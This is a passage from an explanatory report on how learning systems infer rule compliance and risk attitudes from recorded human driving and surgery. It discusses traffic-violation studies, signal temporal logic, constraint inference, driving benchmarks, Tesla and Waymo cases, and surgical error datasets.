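Questionnaires rely on people to report their own intentions. De Winter, Wieringa and colleagues looked for the same distinction in the recorded driving of 520 Dutch learners (*Violations and errors during simulation-based driver training*, 2007). They counted 52 kinds of failure and used factor analysis, which groups failures that tend to occur in the same people. The table shows how strongly some failures were associated with each group, on a scale from −1 to 1.

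| Failure | Violations | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| More than 5 km/h too fast on a motorway | 0.72 | 0.06 |
| Less than 1 second behind the car ahead on a motorway | 0.62 | −0.01 |
| Moving the clutch too quickly when changing gear | 0.68 | −0.09 |
| Drifting away from the lane centre in a bend | −0.13 | 0.59 |
| Approaching a red light too fast | 0.09 | 0.24 |

Close following clearly belongs with speeding here. Running the red light falls among the errors, probably because many of these learners missed the light. The simulator's traffic lights were hard to see and often disappeared behind the rear-view mirror.

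The clutch is harder to explain, since few people would think of a quick gear change as defying a safety rule. The first group may reflect hurry as much as intention, and learners' violation scores correlated strongly with their preference for speed (0.71). De Winter and colleagues did not measure intention and needed the earlier questionnaires to interpret the two groups. Together the groups explained only 11.9% of the variation in failures, so one close approach is weak evidence about the person who made it.

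Mattsson (2019), in *Network models of driver behavior*, objects that later researchers treated as proven Reason and colleagues' hypothesis that errors and violations have different psychological mechanisms. A violation can lead to an error, as when a speeding driver fails to notice a pedestrian. Mattsson counts tailgating as an error to which speeding may contribute, but de Winter and colleagues count close following as a violation.

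### Scoring a drive against a rule

A computer can check recordings automatically only if the rule is written in a precise form. Signal temporal logic is a language for writing rules about quantities that change over time, such as speed or distance. It shows whether a drive satisfies a rule and by how much the drive passes or fails, a margin called robustness.

Suppose that a rule requires drivers to stay at least two seconds behind the car ahead:

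always (gap ≥ 2)

margin = the lowest value of (gap − 2) at any time

Here is a short drive, recorded once a second.

| Time (seconds) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap (seconds) | 2.6 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Gap − 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.6 | −0.8 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The lowest value is −0.8, so the driver breaks the rule by 0.8 seconds. A more lenient rule might let the driver restore the gap within three seconds:

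always (within 3 seconds, gap ≥ 2)

For each moment with at least three seconds left, the computer now finds the highest value in the following three seconds, then takes the lowest of those results. The lowest is 0.1, starting from second 2, so the same drive passes this rule by 0.1 seconds.

In *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Mair and colleagues (2025) write out a German motorway rule that gives drivers time to restore a safe distance only if another vehicle has cut in front of them. A driver who breaks this rule is therefore not just recovering from a cut-in. Huang and colleagues also point out that a simple pass or fail doesn't allow for reasonable deviations, such as briefly exceeding a speed limit to avoid an obstacle. Measuring how far a driver exceeds the limit doesn't solve this by itself, because someone speeding for fun could exceed it by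 the same amount. They also rank their rules, with safe distance at the top, so that a driver may break a lower rule to satisfy a higher one. A learner could use such a ranking to excuse some violations before looking for corner-cutting.

Huang and colleagues used the margins to train a motion planner. In *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (2021), Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis used the logic to score and rank imperfect demonstrations and then build a reward. Their method did better than a form of maximum-entropy IRL in simple simulated tasks. In *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning* (2023), the same researchers extended the approach to robot tasks with several sub-goals, and needed far fewer demonstrations than earlier methods.

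Ranking trips by a safety rule, unlike ranking them by results, doesn't put a lucky close-following trip above a careful one. But it measures obedience, which can differ from what is best for the driver. On the 1% road in the previous section, following closely was the better choice, yet a two-second rule would rank hanging back higher on every road.

### Inferring the limits people respect

Many norms are unwritten, and inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) tries to infer them from behaviour. Given a known reward, the learner looks for the smallest set of limits that explains why the demonstrator gave up some of it. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of drivers who judge the minimum gap to keep based on the traffic, the weather and social norms.

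A common version gives each action a feasibility φ, from 0 for forbidden to 1 for allowed, and combines it with the Boltzmann model. Suppose the known reward is 2 for following closely and 1 for hanging back, so that only a limit can account for the danger. With β = 1,

chance of following closely = φe² / (φe² + e)

Matching this to the driver's record gives the inferred φ.

| Share of trips with close following | Inferred φ |
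|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 10% | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.37 |
| 73% or more | 1 |

A driver who respected no limit would follow closely on 73% of trips, so at that rate the learner concludes that no limit exists. But a driver who accepts the rule and is usually late could easily reach the same rate. In a stricter version, where φ can only be 0 or 1, the learner would abandon the limit after a single breach.

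The formula also shows why the method needs a known reward. Setting φ at 0.04 changes the driver's choices exactly as lowering the reward for close following by 3.2 would. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that many combinations of rewards and limits can explain the same demonstrations, and say researchers usually assume a known reward for this reason. For a risky driver, that means assuming much of what needs to be learned, because the reward includes how much the driver minds danger.

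As defined in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), ICRL also assumes that demonstrators keep to the limits. Liu and colleagues tested four methods under this assumption in a motorway simulation based on recorded German traffic. Nobody knows exactly which limits human drivers respect, so the researchers trained programs to keep at least 20 metres from other cars and used these as demonstrators. Although they kept only recordings without a violation, the learned policies still broke the limit in 19–41% of test runs.

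In a separate test with simulated robots, Liu and colleagues added random actions so that 20%, 50% or 80% of the recordings contained a violation. As that share grew, the learned policies broke the limit more often and earned less reward while obeying it. A maximum-entropy method performed best, but it also did much worse at 80%. They leave designing a more robust method to future work. Corner-cutting is probably harder to handle than these random violations, because recordings of hurried drivers look as if the drivers were obeying a looser limit.

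*Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) allows some violations by giving each action a cost and requiring only that the demonstrator's average cost stay within a budget. The program alternates between finding the best policy under the current costs and raising the costs of the policies it has found, while keeping the demonstrator's average cost within the budget. This prevents one breach from erasing the limit. But if a driver follows too closely on a tenth of trips and that uses up the whole budget, the learner will treat a tenth as the permitted share, whether those trips were tolerated exceptions or lapses in standards.

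Comparing people may help detect corner-cutting. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) infer both the limits a group shares and each person's own preferences. In principle, this could separate a common norm from one driver's hurry, but if everyone in the group hurries, they would still appear to share a looser norm.

### Imitating people while penalising violations

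Learners can also aim both to behave like people and to stay within limits. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2025) takes the limits from the demonstrations. If the demonstrators cut corners, the limits have to come from another source.

An earlier example is the method that Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Realistic Traffic Agents in Closed-loop*, developed to simulate realistic traffic. Their program tries to minimise

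difference from human driving + λ × number of infractions

where λ sets how far it will depart from human driving to avoid an infraction. It learned from recordings of real motorway driving and from simulated emergencies, such as sudden cut-ins. In types of emergency it had not seen in training, the collision rate was 5.0%, compared with 11.8% for imitation alone. A program trained only to avoid infractions drove unnaturally, slowing down needlessly to stay out of trouble.

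In another test, imitation alone led to collisions in 12.1% of emergencies, and adding the penalty and the simulated emergencies cut this to 3.6%. However, the simulated cars then matched ordinary motorway recordings slightly less closely, with their average distance from the real cars after five seconds rising from 4.5 to 5.2 metres.

Zhang and colleagues counted only collisions and leaving the road as infractions, so the late driver does nothing wrong by their definition unless there is a crash. They also note that the human recordings may contain no infractions, in which case the penalty corrects only the program's mistakes in copying people.

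Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, penalise rule breaches directly. They translated parts of the UK Highway Code, covering safe speed, following distance and giving way, into logical rules. They first trained a model to imitate demonstrations, then trained it further with a reward based on these rules and the demonstrations. Each rule that applies in a scene scores +1 if the model obeys it and −1 if it doesn't. The reward is the average of these scores, plus 0.05 times the share of rules obeyed, minus the squared difference between the model's controls and the demonstrator's.

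This reward determines whether the learner copies the demonstrator when the demonstrator breaks a rule. If only one rule applies, obeying it instead of breaking it raises the reward by 2.05. Throttle runs from 0 to 1, so departing from the demonstrator's throttle lowers the reward by at most 1, and obeying gives a higher reward even if it means doing the opposite of the demonstrator. If three rules apply, obeying one more raises the reward by only 0.68, so copying the demonstrator can give a higher reward.

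On about 3,600 held-out images, the best version raised the overall pass rate from 92.9% to 97.6%. It always slowed as required when it had to give way, which the imitation-only model never did. The score for following distance improved much less, from 0.75 to 0.80 on a scale from −1 to 1. Dagda and colleagues think this rule is harder because the safe gap keeps changing with the traffic and the road.

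Some of the improvement may have come from the extra training alone. The average throttle error also fell from 47% to 19%, which suggests the model had not finished learning to imitate by the end of the first stage. Dagda and colleagues retrained the model with each rule removed in turn, but not with all three removed, which would have shown how much the rules contributed.

In the most relevant result, the imitation-only model obeyed the safe-speed rule on icy roads 43.6% of the time, while the rule-trained models always obeyed it. Dagda and colleagues explain that the first model had learned to match demonstrations that sometimes broke the rules. An outside norm should help most in that situation, but all the data came from the CARLA driving simulator, and the demonstrator was an automated agent that followed waypoints, managed its speed and reacted to red lights and obstacles. The agent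 could ignore ice, but it had no human motives for speeding, such as being late for work, and could not regret its speed afterward.

Some of the roads labelled icy could have been merely wet. Dagda and colleagues list only clear and rainy weather among the conditions they recorded, and a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, labelled the road surfaces. The researchers also scored the model's chosen actions by projecting the car's motion a short way ahead, without letting the model drive, so the test doesn't show whether it would have avoided accidents.

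### Danger without a written rule

No highway code covers carrying a cup of water past a laptop. Chen, Dominguez-Kuhne and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields*, substitute the general knowledge of an AI model for a written rule. They asked a language model to rate about 60,000 pairs of household objects for safety, which provides a starting judgement, or prior, for each pair. A vision model matches what the robot sees to these objects. The researchers then measured how far apart a person kept objects in seven videos. Their basic safety score is

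share of demonstrated distances below d × prior chance that the pair is safe

where d is the distance between the two objects.

Suppose the prior for a cup and a laptop is 0.2, and a careful person brings them within 20 cm only 10% of the time. The score at 20 cm is then 0.02. If a careless person does so 90% of the time, it rises to 0.18, but it can never exceed the prior of 0.2. The language model's judgement therefore limits how far a reckless demonstrator can make an action look safe. (Chen and colleagues relax this limit somewhat as the objects move apart, because otherwise the robot would be too cautious.)

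They did not test a reckless demonstrator. The person in the videos was told to move each object in a natural, non-risky way, and the method treats every distance in the recordings as safe. In two test scenes, it picked the same most and least risky paths as a group of 17 people. In another test, 14 people rated the riskiness of robot movements, and those planned with the method received one of the two best ratings 196 times out of 224, compared with 191 times for those by a human operator. These small studies measure whether people think a movement looks safe. Chen and colleagues also warn that the prior doesn't necessarily match human judgement, so it has less authority than a rule that people have debated and adopted.

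### Whom to believe when someone breaks a rule

A broken rule doesn't prove that someone cut a corner. De Winter and colleagues point out that driving through a red light is legally a violation even if the driver never saw the light. They mention a proposal to simplify matters by treating every departure from a rule as intentional, but a learner that did this would mistake drivers who missed the light for drivers who were willing to take the risk.

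The rule may also be bad. HPOG, which works on human performance in the oil and gas industry, describes most non-compliance as a rational response to working arrangements, and says some jobs cannot be done if people follow the rules strictly. NOPSEMA, Australia's offshore energy regulator, says in *Human factors* that violations are usually well-intentioned, and that some are so routine that most of a workplace commits them. In an emergency, breaking a rule can even be the safest choice. HSA gives the example of the pilot who landed an airliner on the Hudson River.

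The person may instead disagree with the rule. The standard definition of a violation, which *Understanding frustration triggers and emotional responses in driving situations* repeats, refers to "practices believed necessary" for safe operation, without specifying who has to believe it. If the driver doesn't believe a practice is necessary, ignoring it may reflect a real preference.

The best argument for trusting behaviour is that it contains information the rule-makers lacked. If careful people with plenty of time all ignore a limit, it may well be too strict. But most drivers have seen few or no accidents, while rule-makers can draw on thousands and can also consider the people a driver's choices endanger.

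That last point can reverse the answer. The table compares three policies for an automated car on ordinary trips, again with an equal mix of roads with crash risks of 1%, 2% and 4%. Losses are averages per trip relative to the best choice on each road. The first column counts only the harm of a crash to the driver, set at 60, and the second adds another 60 for harm to other people.

| Policy | Loss to the driver | Loss including harm to others |
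|---|---|---|
| Copy the hurried driver | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| Obey a rule to hang back on every road | 0.13 | 0 |
| Do what the driver would calmly choose for themselves | 0 | 0.07 |

If only the driver's interests matter, a rigid rule does worse than the driver's bad habits, because it forbids close following on the 1% road, where the risk is worth taking. If we also count injuries to other people, the rule is right on all three roads. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why the rule should get more weight on a public road than in a sport where people endanger only themselves.

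The standard a person endorses on reflection fits the idea of corner-cutting best, because a driver who cuts corners when running late breaks their own standard. Using it also avoids accusing someone of cutting corners when they have thought about a rule and rejected it. But somebody has to ask people what they endorse, and they may give the respectable answer. Reason and colleagues raised a similar doubt about their own survey, noting that women might report more lapses because they were more honest. Even a sincere answer can rest on a false belief about the danger, and it can't settle how much risk the driver may impose on others.

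For risks to other people, a learner should start from the stated rule and relax it only on good evidence that it is wrong. For risks that fall only on the demonstrator, that person's considered view should usually take priority over the rule. In both cases, if people still break the rule when they have plenty of time, haste isn't the explanation, and the learner has to consider that they didn't notice the breach, can't comply or don't accept the rule.

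## Driving data: what human drivers do and what the rules say

Researchers can count traffic violations in recordings of ordinary traffic without asking the drivers anything. The counts are high, but they depend heavily on how researchers define each rule, and they are only a limited guide to drivers' attitudes to risk.

### The three-second test

In *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior*, Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues (2022) measured how closely American drivers follow two rules. They used the Open Motion dataset from the self-driving-car company Waymo, which contains 103,354 recordings of 20 seconds each from six US cities.

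Their distance test follows the advice to stay three seconds behind the car ahead. Once a second, the program draws a line from the front of each vehicle to the point it would reach in three seconds at its current speed. If the line hits another vehicle heading in a similar direction, the driver's conformity score is

distance to the vehicle ahead / distance covered in three seconds

If the line hits nothing, the score is 1. A driver who needs 9 metres and leaves 8.5 scores 0.94. For speed, the score is the speed limit divided by the vehicle's speed, capped at 1.

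The average score was 0.867 for distance and 0.967 for speed. Just over half of the drivers kept the three-second distance strictly, and almost 80% scored at least 0.75. Drivers strictly observed the speed limit more than 60% of the time, and speed scores below 0.75 were rare. (Bogdoll and colleagues describe 0.75 as driving 25% over the limit, but by their formula it is 33%.)

Bogdoll and colleagues conclude that drivers follow the distance rule less closely than the speed rule. This conclusion depends partly on how the rules are scored. A driver who stays 2.25 seconds behind the car ahead gets the same score, 0.75, as one who exceeds the speed limit by a third, and few people would consider these equally serious. A driver who always stays exactly two seconds behind would obey the two-second rule used as an example in the previous section but would score only 0.67 here.

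The distance figures also count drivers with an empty road ahead as fully compliant. Some of the "strict" half may have had nobody to follow, and the published figures don't separate them from drivers who chose to keep their distance.

Errors in the recordings have the opposite effect. The number of drivers rises slightly at the shortest distances, which Bogdoll and colleagues attribute to perception errors, mostly vehicles that the sensors wrongly recorded as overlapping.

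Both tests leave out some vehicles. The distance test excludes those moving slower than 5 km/h, which are usually parked, queuing or waiting at a light. The speed test excludes those moving below 80% of the limit, since a driver stuck in traffic has no chance to speed. That is sensible, but it also removes people who choose to drive slowly, so the 60% describes only drivers travelling near or above the limit.

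The three-second distance is a recommendation in the United States, not a law. Bogdoll and colleagues used it to stand in for a German law that requires drivers to leave enough room to stop if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. An American driver who leaves two seconds falls short of a recommendation they may not know about.

### German motorways and other recordings

In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020) translated German motorway rules into logical formulas, with help from lawyers and court decisions. They then checked whether more than 2,500 vehicles, mostly from drone recordings of German motorways, followed these rules. They found that 62.9% kept a safe distance throughout, 77.9% kept to the speed limits, and 36.6% obeyed every rule tested.

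Their safe distance is the smallest gap that would prevent a crash if the leader braked as hard as possible:

v² / (2a) − w² / (2b) + v × t

where v and w are the speeds of the follower and the leader, a and b are how hard each can brake, and t is the follower's reaction time. Maierhofer and colleagues set a at 10 m/s², b at 10.5 m/s² and t at 0.3 seconds. If both vehicles travel at 108 km/h, the follower needs only 11 metres. The three-second rule would demand 90.

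The test counts even a single moment of being too close as a failure, apart from a three-second allowance after another car cuts in, which may help explain why more than a third of drivers failed such a lenient test. The required gap also grows quickly when the follower is faster than the car ahead. It is 29 metres for a car doing 126 km/h behind one doing 108, so some of the failures may have been drivers who closed in on a slower car just before overtaking it. The speed figure also has to be interpreted carefully, because the rule limits trucks to 80 km/h even where cars have no limit.

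A reaction time of 0.3 seconds suits a computer better than a person. Raising it to 1 second increases the 11 metres to 32. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) used 1 second in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* and found many more breaches than an earlier study that left out reaction time. In recordings of merging traffic, drivers were too close about 8% of the time in Germany and 4% in China. In both countries, roughly one lane change in four left too little room for the vehicle behind.

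The table lists these results alongside those from *Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations* (Kurenkov, Marvi and colleagues, 2024), which examined four more datasets.

| Recordings | Test | What the percentage counts | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, US cities | Three seconds behind | Drivers | Just under 50% |
| German motorways | Room to stop, 0.3 s reaction | Vehicles that ever failed | 37% |
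| German motorways | Speed limits | Vehicles that ever failed | 22% |
| German merging traffic | Room to stop, 1 s reaction | Time | 8% |
| Chinese merging traffic | Room to stop, 1 s reaction | Time | 4% |
| Lyft, nuPlan, Argoverse 2, DeepUrban | No faster than about 50 km/h | Tracked road users | 0.8–6.3% |
| Lyft, nuPlan, Argoverse 2, DeepUrban | At least 2 s from a collision | Tracked road users | 0–0.4% |

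The tests in the first and last rows measure different things, so the last row is less reassuring than it looks. Time to collision is how long two vehicles would take to hit each other if both kept their current speed and direction. If one car follows another at a distance of 15 metres and both are doing 108 km/h, the second car is half a second behind the first, but the time to collision is infinite because the gap isn't closing. A time-to-collision test therefore misses steady close following, which is dangerous only if one of the cars changes speed or direction.

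The speed row is also hard to interpret because Kurenkov and colleagues applied one threshold to every road, regardless of its speed limit. The data also contain measurement errors, and some vehicles in the Lyft data appear to travel at almost 100 metres per second, or 360 km/h. About 10% of road users in the Lyft data and 12% in Argoverse 2 pass the threshold for violent braking or acceleration, compared with none in DeepUrban, which drones recorded. A learner that treated these figures as accurate would infer that road users in Lyft and Argoverse 2 drive far more wildly, when much of the difference probably comes from the sensors.

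### When the human driver sets the standard

Developers of driving software compare their programs on benchmarks, and some of these also score the human driver. A common one is NAVSIM, in which a program sees a recorded scene and plans the next four seconds. According to *Driving on Registers* (2026), the human drivers in the first version's test set score 94.8 out of 100. They get 100 for avoiding collisions they would be to blame for, 100 for staying on the road, 100 for time to collision, 99.9 for comfort and 87.5 for progress. The first two multiply the average of the others, in which time to collision and progress have a weight of 5 each and comfort has a weight of 2:

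(5 × 100 + 2 × 99.9 + 5 × 87.5) / 12 = 94.8

Almost all the points the human drivers lose are for driving too slowly. *TerraTransfer++* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 95.5 for a planner that learned without human demonstrations. The humans would match it if their progress score rose from 87.5 to 89.2, so a planner can beat people on this benchmark without driving more safely. The humans' near-perfect safety scores don't show that they follow the rules, because the five parts of the benchmark score don't include following distance or the speed limit.

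The second version of NAVSIM adds rules, including one on traffic lights, but ignores a program's violation if the human driver broke the same rule in the same scene. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) explain in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* that this is meant to avoid penalising a program for errors in the labels, or for reasonable manoeuvres such as briefly entering the opposite lane to get round an obstacle.

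This works well for the obstacle, but it also excuses a program for running a red light if the human ran it too. The filter can't distinguish a justified exception from corner-cutting, so it excuses any violation the human also committed. *DriveFuture* (2026) reports separate scores from before and after a correction to this filter, because the earlier code could penalise a program for violations that the human had also committed.

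### Why conformity is a poor measure of attitude

Suppose a careful driver is travelling at 20 metres per second when another car, at the same speed, pulls in 30 metres ahead. The driver slows to 18 metres per second, at which a three-second gap is 54 metres, and reaches that gap after 12 seconds. The driver's score on the three-second test rises steadily from 0.56 to 1 and averages 0.87 over a 20-second recording, which is also the average for the whole Waymo dataset. A driver who deliberately stays 2.6 seconds behind the car ahead for the full 20 seconds gets the same average score.

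A learner could make an exception for cut-ins, as the German motorway rule does, but traffic also affects behaviour in other ways. In dense traffic, a large gap invites more cut-ins, so keeping the recommended distance delays a driver more than it would on a quiet road. Esterle and colleagues found that Chinese drivers overtook with too small a speed advantage more often than German drivers did. They suggested that differences in regulations, in how people interpret "significant" or in the traffic itself might explain this. They had applied German law to both countries, with a 10 km/h threshold taken from a court ruling about trucks.

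Enforcement also makes it harder to infer risk attitudes from driving data. Bogdoll and colleagues expected more speeding than they found, and suggest that heavier penalties may explain the difference. Suppose speeding would save a driver time worth 1, and the driver stays within the limit. A learner that doesn't account for fines infers that the expected harm from a crash must be worth at least 1 to this driver. If the expected fine is worth 0.6, the true figure could be as low as 0.4. Police rarely measure following distances, so the same learner might infer that drivers fear crashes caused by speed more than crashes caused by tailgating, when fear of fines explains the difference.

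These problems would matter less if the recordings showed the same person in different conditions, but 20 seconds is too short for a circumstance like being late for work to change. The ten-person driving game described earlier was much smaller, but everyone in it faced the same leader. An analyst comparing two drivers in the Waymo data is usually also comparing different roads, levels of traffic and unknown reasons for the trip.

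The recordings are still useful because they give a good picture of what a car will meet on the road. A program that predicts that every driver will leave a three-second gap will often be wrong.

### How people want to be driven

Many researchers have assumed that a self-driving car should copy its owner's style. Basu, Yang and colleagues tested this assumption with 15 students in a driving simulator (*Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, 2018). The students first drove a 9.6-mile course. In a later session they rode as passengers through some of the same manoeuvres in four styles: their own, another participant's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. The researchers did not tell them that one of the styles was theirs, and also changed the scenery and smoothed out telltale wobbles.

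On average, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own. On each of the four tasks, 80–93% chose the style they had rated as most like their own driving, but 46–67% were wrong about which style that was. The correlation in defensiveness was 0.86 between the style they preferred and the style they thought was theirs, but only 0.40 between the style they thought was theirs and their actual style.

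The students may have liked a style because it seemed like theirs, or assumed that a style they liked was theirs. The second explanation is quite plausible, since many drivers in Zhang and Steinbach's survey rated themselves safer than others.

The result is weaker than it first appears. The preference for defensive driving was statistically significant on only two of the four tasks, and on one task the students' average choice was more aggressive than their own driving. The main statistical test also treated about 60 choices as independent, although they came from 15 people. And the students could choose only among four styles, so the experiment doesn't show how defensively they would ideally want a car to drive.

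A later simulator study, *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), had similar findings. Most participants preferred a passive style that adapted to traffic, and only some preferred a style like their own. Many did not recognise their own style, and they generally rated it significantly lower than the passive one.

The studies show that a car trained on its owner's driving may well be more aggressive than its owner wants. They don't show that people disapprove of the risks they take at the wheel, though some may. Being a passenger is a different experience, and Basu and colleagues cite earlier work in which people preferred lower speeds when they weren't in control. A driver knows when the brakes are about to go on, while a passenger has to trust the car, so the same person with the same dislike of crashes could reasonably want a larger gap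 as a passenger. The people in the simulator also weren't running late, as real drivers sometimes are.

### Tesla and Waymo

Driving software may break a traffic rule because its makers programmed it to or because it learned to from people. Tesla's recall of early 2022 is the clearest case of programming. The company's report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, covered 53,822 cars with a test version of its Full Self-Driving software. An optional feature let these cars roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 miles per hour if they detected no relevant traffic, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, if visibility was good, and if every road at the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less.

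Someone had to write that list of conditions, so the cars didn't simply learn to roll through stop signs from demonstrations. The engineers may still have been imitating people, since human drivers commonly do this. Tesla disabled the feature with a software update and said it knew of no crashes caused by it.

Later cases are harder to explain. In February 2023 Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars because their software could, among other faults, let them enter a junction with a stop sign without stopping completely. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million Teslas, after 58 reports of traffic violations that included running red lights and driving into oncoming lanes. By then Tesla had switched to a neural network trained largely on recordings of human driving, so the violations may come from bad habits in the recordings.

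But a car may run a red light because it failed to detect the light or because it learned to ignore it. NHTSA noted that several cars had made the same mistake at one junction in Maryland, which suggests a problem with how the software handled that junction more than a general tendency to ignore red lights. A public count of violations can't distinguish between these causes. That would require knowing what the car detected and how the human drivers in its training data behaved at similar junctions.

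Waymo, by contrast, changed its cars' driving style on purpose. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in late 2025 that Waymo had made its robotaxis more assertive, and quoted a company director who said this was necessary to expand in busy San Francisco. Public accounts are less clear about how Waymo did this. Engineers could have changed the reward, selected different demonstrations, or both. In September 2025 police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn, but a single incident doesn't show that the new style was to blame.

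Bogdoll and colleagues make a good argument for some assertiveness. They think that people accept small departures from the rules because these keep traffic moving, and that a car which never makes them can disrupt the flow. Maierhofer and colleagues reply, in effect, that automated cars react faster than people and so can keep a legal distance without holding anyone up. This is convincing for following distance, because a car that reacts faster needs a smaller gap, but it doesn't help a car stuck at a busy junction waiting for a long enough gap. That car could still be more assertive without breaking the rules, by accepting a smaller gap that is still legal.

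### The moments that are missing from the logs

Most recorded driving is uneventful, so it shows little about how drivers handle danger. Xiong and colleagues estimate from US crash rates that a car has a collision about once in 16,000 hours of driving. The Waymo recordings total 574 hours, and a single car driving for that long would have about a 4% chance of a collision. A learner can't work out from so few crashes how dangerous a habit is, or whether drivers judge its danger correctly.

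Less extreme events are also rare. In *RedLight-VLA*, Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) found that hard braking appeared in about 1.5% of the frames in their driving logs and moving off from a standstill in about 2.8%. A program that minimises its average error can get these moments wrong and still look accurate.

RedLight-VLA is their attempt to fix this without collecting more data. It makes two changes to how a driving model learns from recordings. First, frames in which the human brakes or accelerates sharply get more weight, up to a maximum of 15. If every hard-braking frame had a weight of 15 and every other frame a weight of 1, hard braking's share of the total weight would rise from 1.5% to about 19%. Second, the model is also trained to output whether a traffic light applies to it, the light's colour and the stop line's position. Existing perception software provides these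 labels, so nobody has to add them by hand.

| Measure at traffic lights | Ordinary training | RedLight-VLA |
|---|---|---|
| Planned path crosses the line at red | 7.3% | 6.8% |
| Planned path stops at green | 3.2% | 3.9% |
| Speed error at the stop line | 0.82 m/s | 0.71 m/s |

The model became slightly better at stopping for red lights and slightly worse at going on green, which Sudhakar and colleagues call a conservative bias. They give no margins of error, and they compared the model's planned paths with recordings instead of letting it drive, so the half-point improvement at red lights may not carry over to the road.

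RedLight-VLA counts a red-light error only when the human driver stayed behind the line. If the human ran the light, a model that does the same is not marked wrong, much as in NAVSIM. Unlike training with rule penalties, RedLight-VLA teaches the model where the rule applies but still rewards it for matching the driver.

The extra weight on hard braking has a similar weakness. The weights depend only on the car's motion, so braking hard because a child runs into the road counts the same as braking hard after following too closely. As a result, the model learns more from tailgaters when their tailgating has forced them to brake hard. Sudhakar and colleagues also acknowledge that no weighting can teach a behaviour that is missing from the logs.

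Xiong and colleagues avoid the shortage of dangerous situations in driving logs by training without human examples. Their program learned by controlling every car in a simulation that covered 2.4 billion kilometres and included many collisions and near misses. Its reward combines goals such as arriving, avoiding collisions and obeying simple rules, and the weights on these goals vary at random from one simulated driver to the next. This produces both cautious and bold drivers, within a range the engineers choose. The method can teach a car to handle situations that are rare in the logs, but it doesn't show how much danger real drivers are willing to accept.

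## Surgical data: errors, style and skipped safety steps

Surgery seems better suited than driving to studying attitudes to risk, because a recording can cover a whole operation instead of 20 seconds of traffic, and experts can compare it with a written standard. In robotic surgery, the surgeon works from a console, and a machine such as the da Vinci holds the instruments and can log their every movement. In ordinary keyhole (laparoscopic) surgery, the surgeon holds the instruments, and the only recording is video from the camera inside the patient. According to *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026), about three-quarters of minimally invasive abdominal operations in a US sample from 2012–2019 were laparoscopic. Neither kind of recording shows how dangerous the surgeon thought the next cut was.

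### Errors on the practice bench

JIGSAWS is a public dataset of eight surgeons practising on a da Vinci surgical robot. It contains video, instrument motion (position, speed and angle), skill ratings, and a list of the gestures in each trial, such as positioning the needle or pulling the thread through. *Analysis of Executional and Procedural Errors in Dry-lab Robotic Surgery Experiments* (Hutchinson, Li and colleagues, 2021) added error labels for two of the tasks, suturing fabric and passing a needle through rings. Two or three annotators watched each gesture and marked any execution errors. They found at least one error in 345 of 750 suturing gestures (46%) and in 159 of 513 needle-passing gestures (31%).

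| Error | Suturing | Needle passing |
|---|---|---|
| Several attempts, or needle not following its curve | 156 | 99 |
| Instrument out of the camera's view | 154 | 61 |
| Needle held wrongly | 75 | 10 |
| Needle dropped | 3 | 3 |

In suturing, 120 of the 154 cases of an instrument leaving the camera's view happened while the surgeon was pulling the thread through with the left hand. The surgeons couldn't move the camera in these trials, so a long pull took the instrument off the screen. Hutchinson and colleagues point out that the surgeons could have pulled hand over hand instead, but the high error rate still partly reflects the set-up, not just carelessness.

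Most of the other errors look like limited skill. In suturing, surgeons with more hours of robotic experience made fewer execution errors. Needle passing showed no such pattern, although trials rated expert-level had fewer errors than those rated novice-level. Suturing trials with more execution errors also took longer (a correlation of 0.84), which is evidence against corner-cutting, since that should save time. Some of the correlation arises because novices are both slower and clumsier, but a second attempt at a stitch also adds time.

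The researchers also compared the order of gestures with a standard sequence for each task. In suturing, the experts departed from it 11 times in 10 trials, the intermediate surgeons twice in 10, and the novices 23 times in 19. Experts therefore departed from the standard order almost as often as novices did, but for different reasons. One expert made the same harmless change in several trials, which looks like personal style, while the novices' departures followed no pattern. A learner that treated the standard order as a safety norm would count that expert as a repeat offender. (Not every departure was harmless, since suturing trials with more of them tended to get lower skill ratings.)

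We can learn very little about surgeons' attitudes to risk from JIGSAWS, because nobody was at risk. Pushing a needle sideways may tear a patient's tissue, but on a fabric pad the worst consequence for the surgeon is a lower rating. So a surgeon who would be horrified by a tear has much the same reasons to be careful on the pad as one who wouldn't mind.

### A checkpoint in gallbladder removal

Keyhole gallbladder removal has real consequences and a checkpoint that reviewers can see on video. The surgeon has to cut the duct and the artery that lead to the gallbladder, and the great danger is cutting the wrong structure. Grüter, Daams and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical quality assessment of critical view of safety*, put the rate of bile duct injury at around 0.5%. Before cutting anything, the surgeon is supposed to reach the "critical view of safety", which has three conditions:

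- No fat or fibrous tissue obscures the triangle between the gallbladder's duct, the main duct from the liver and the liver's edge.
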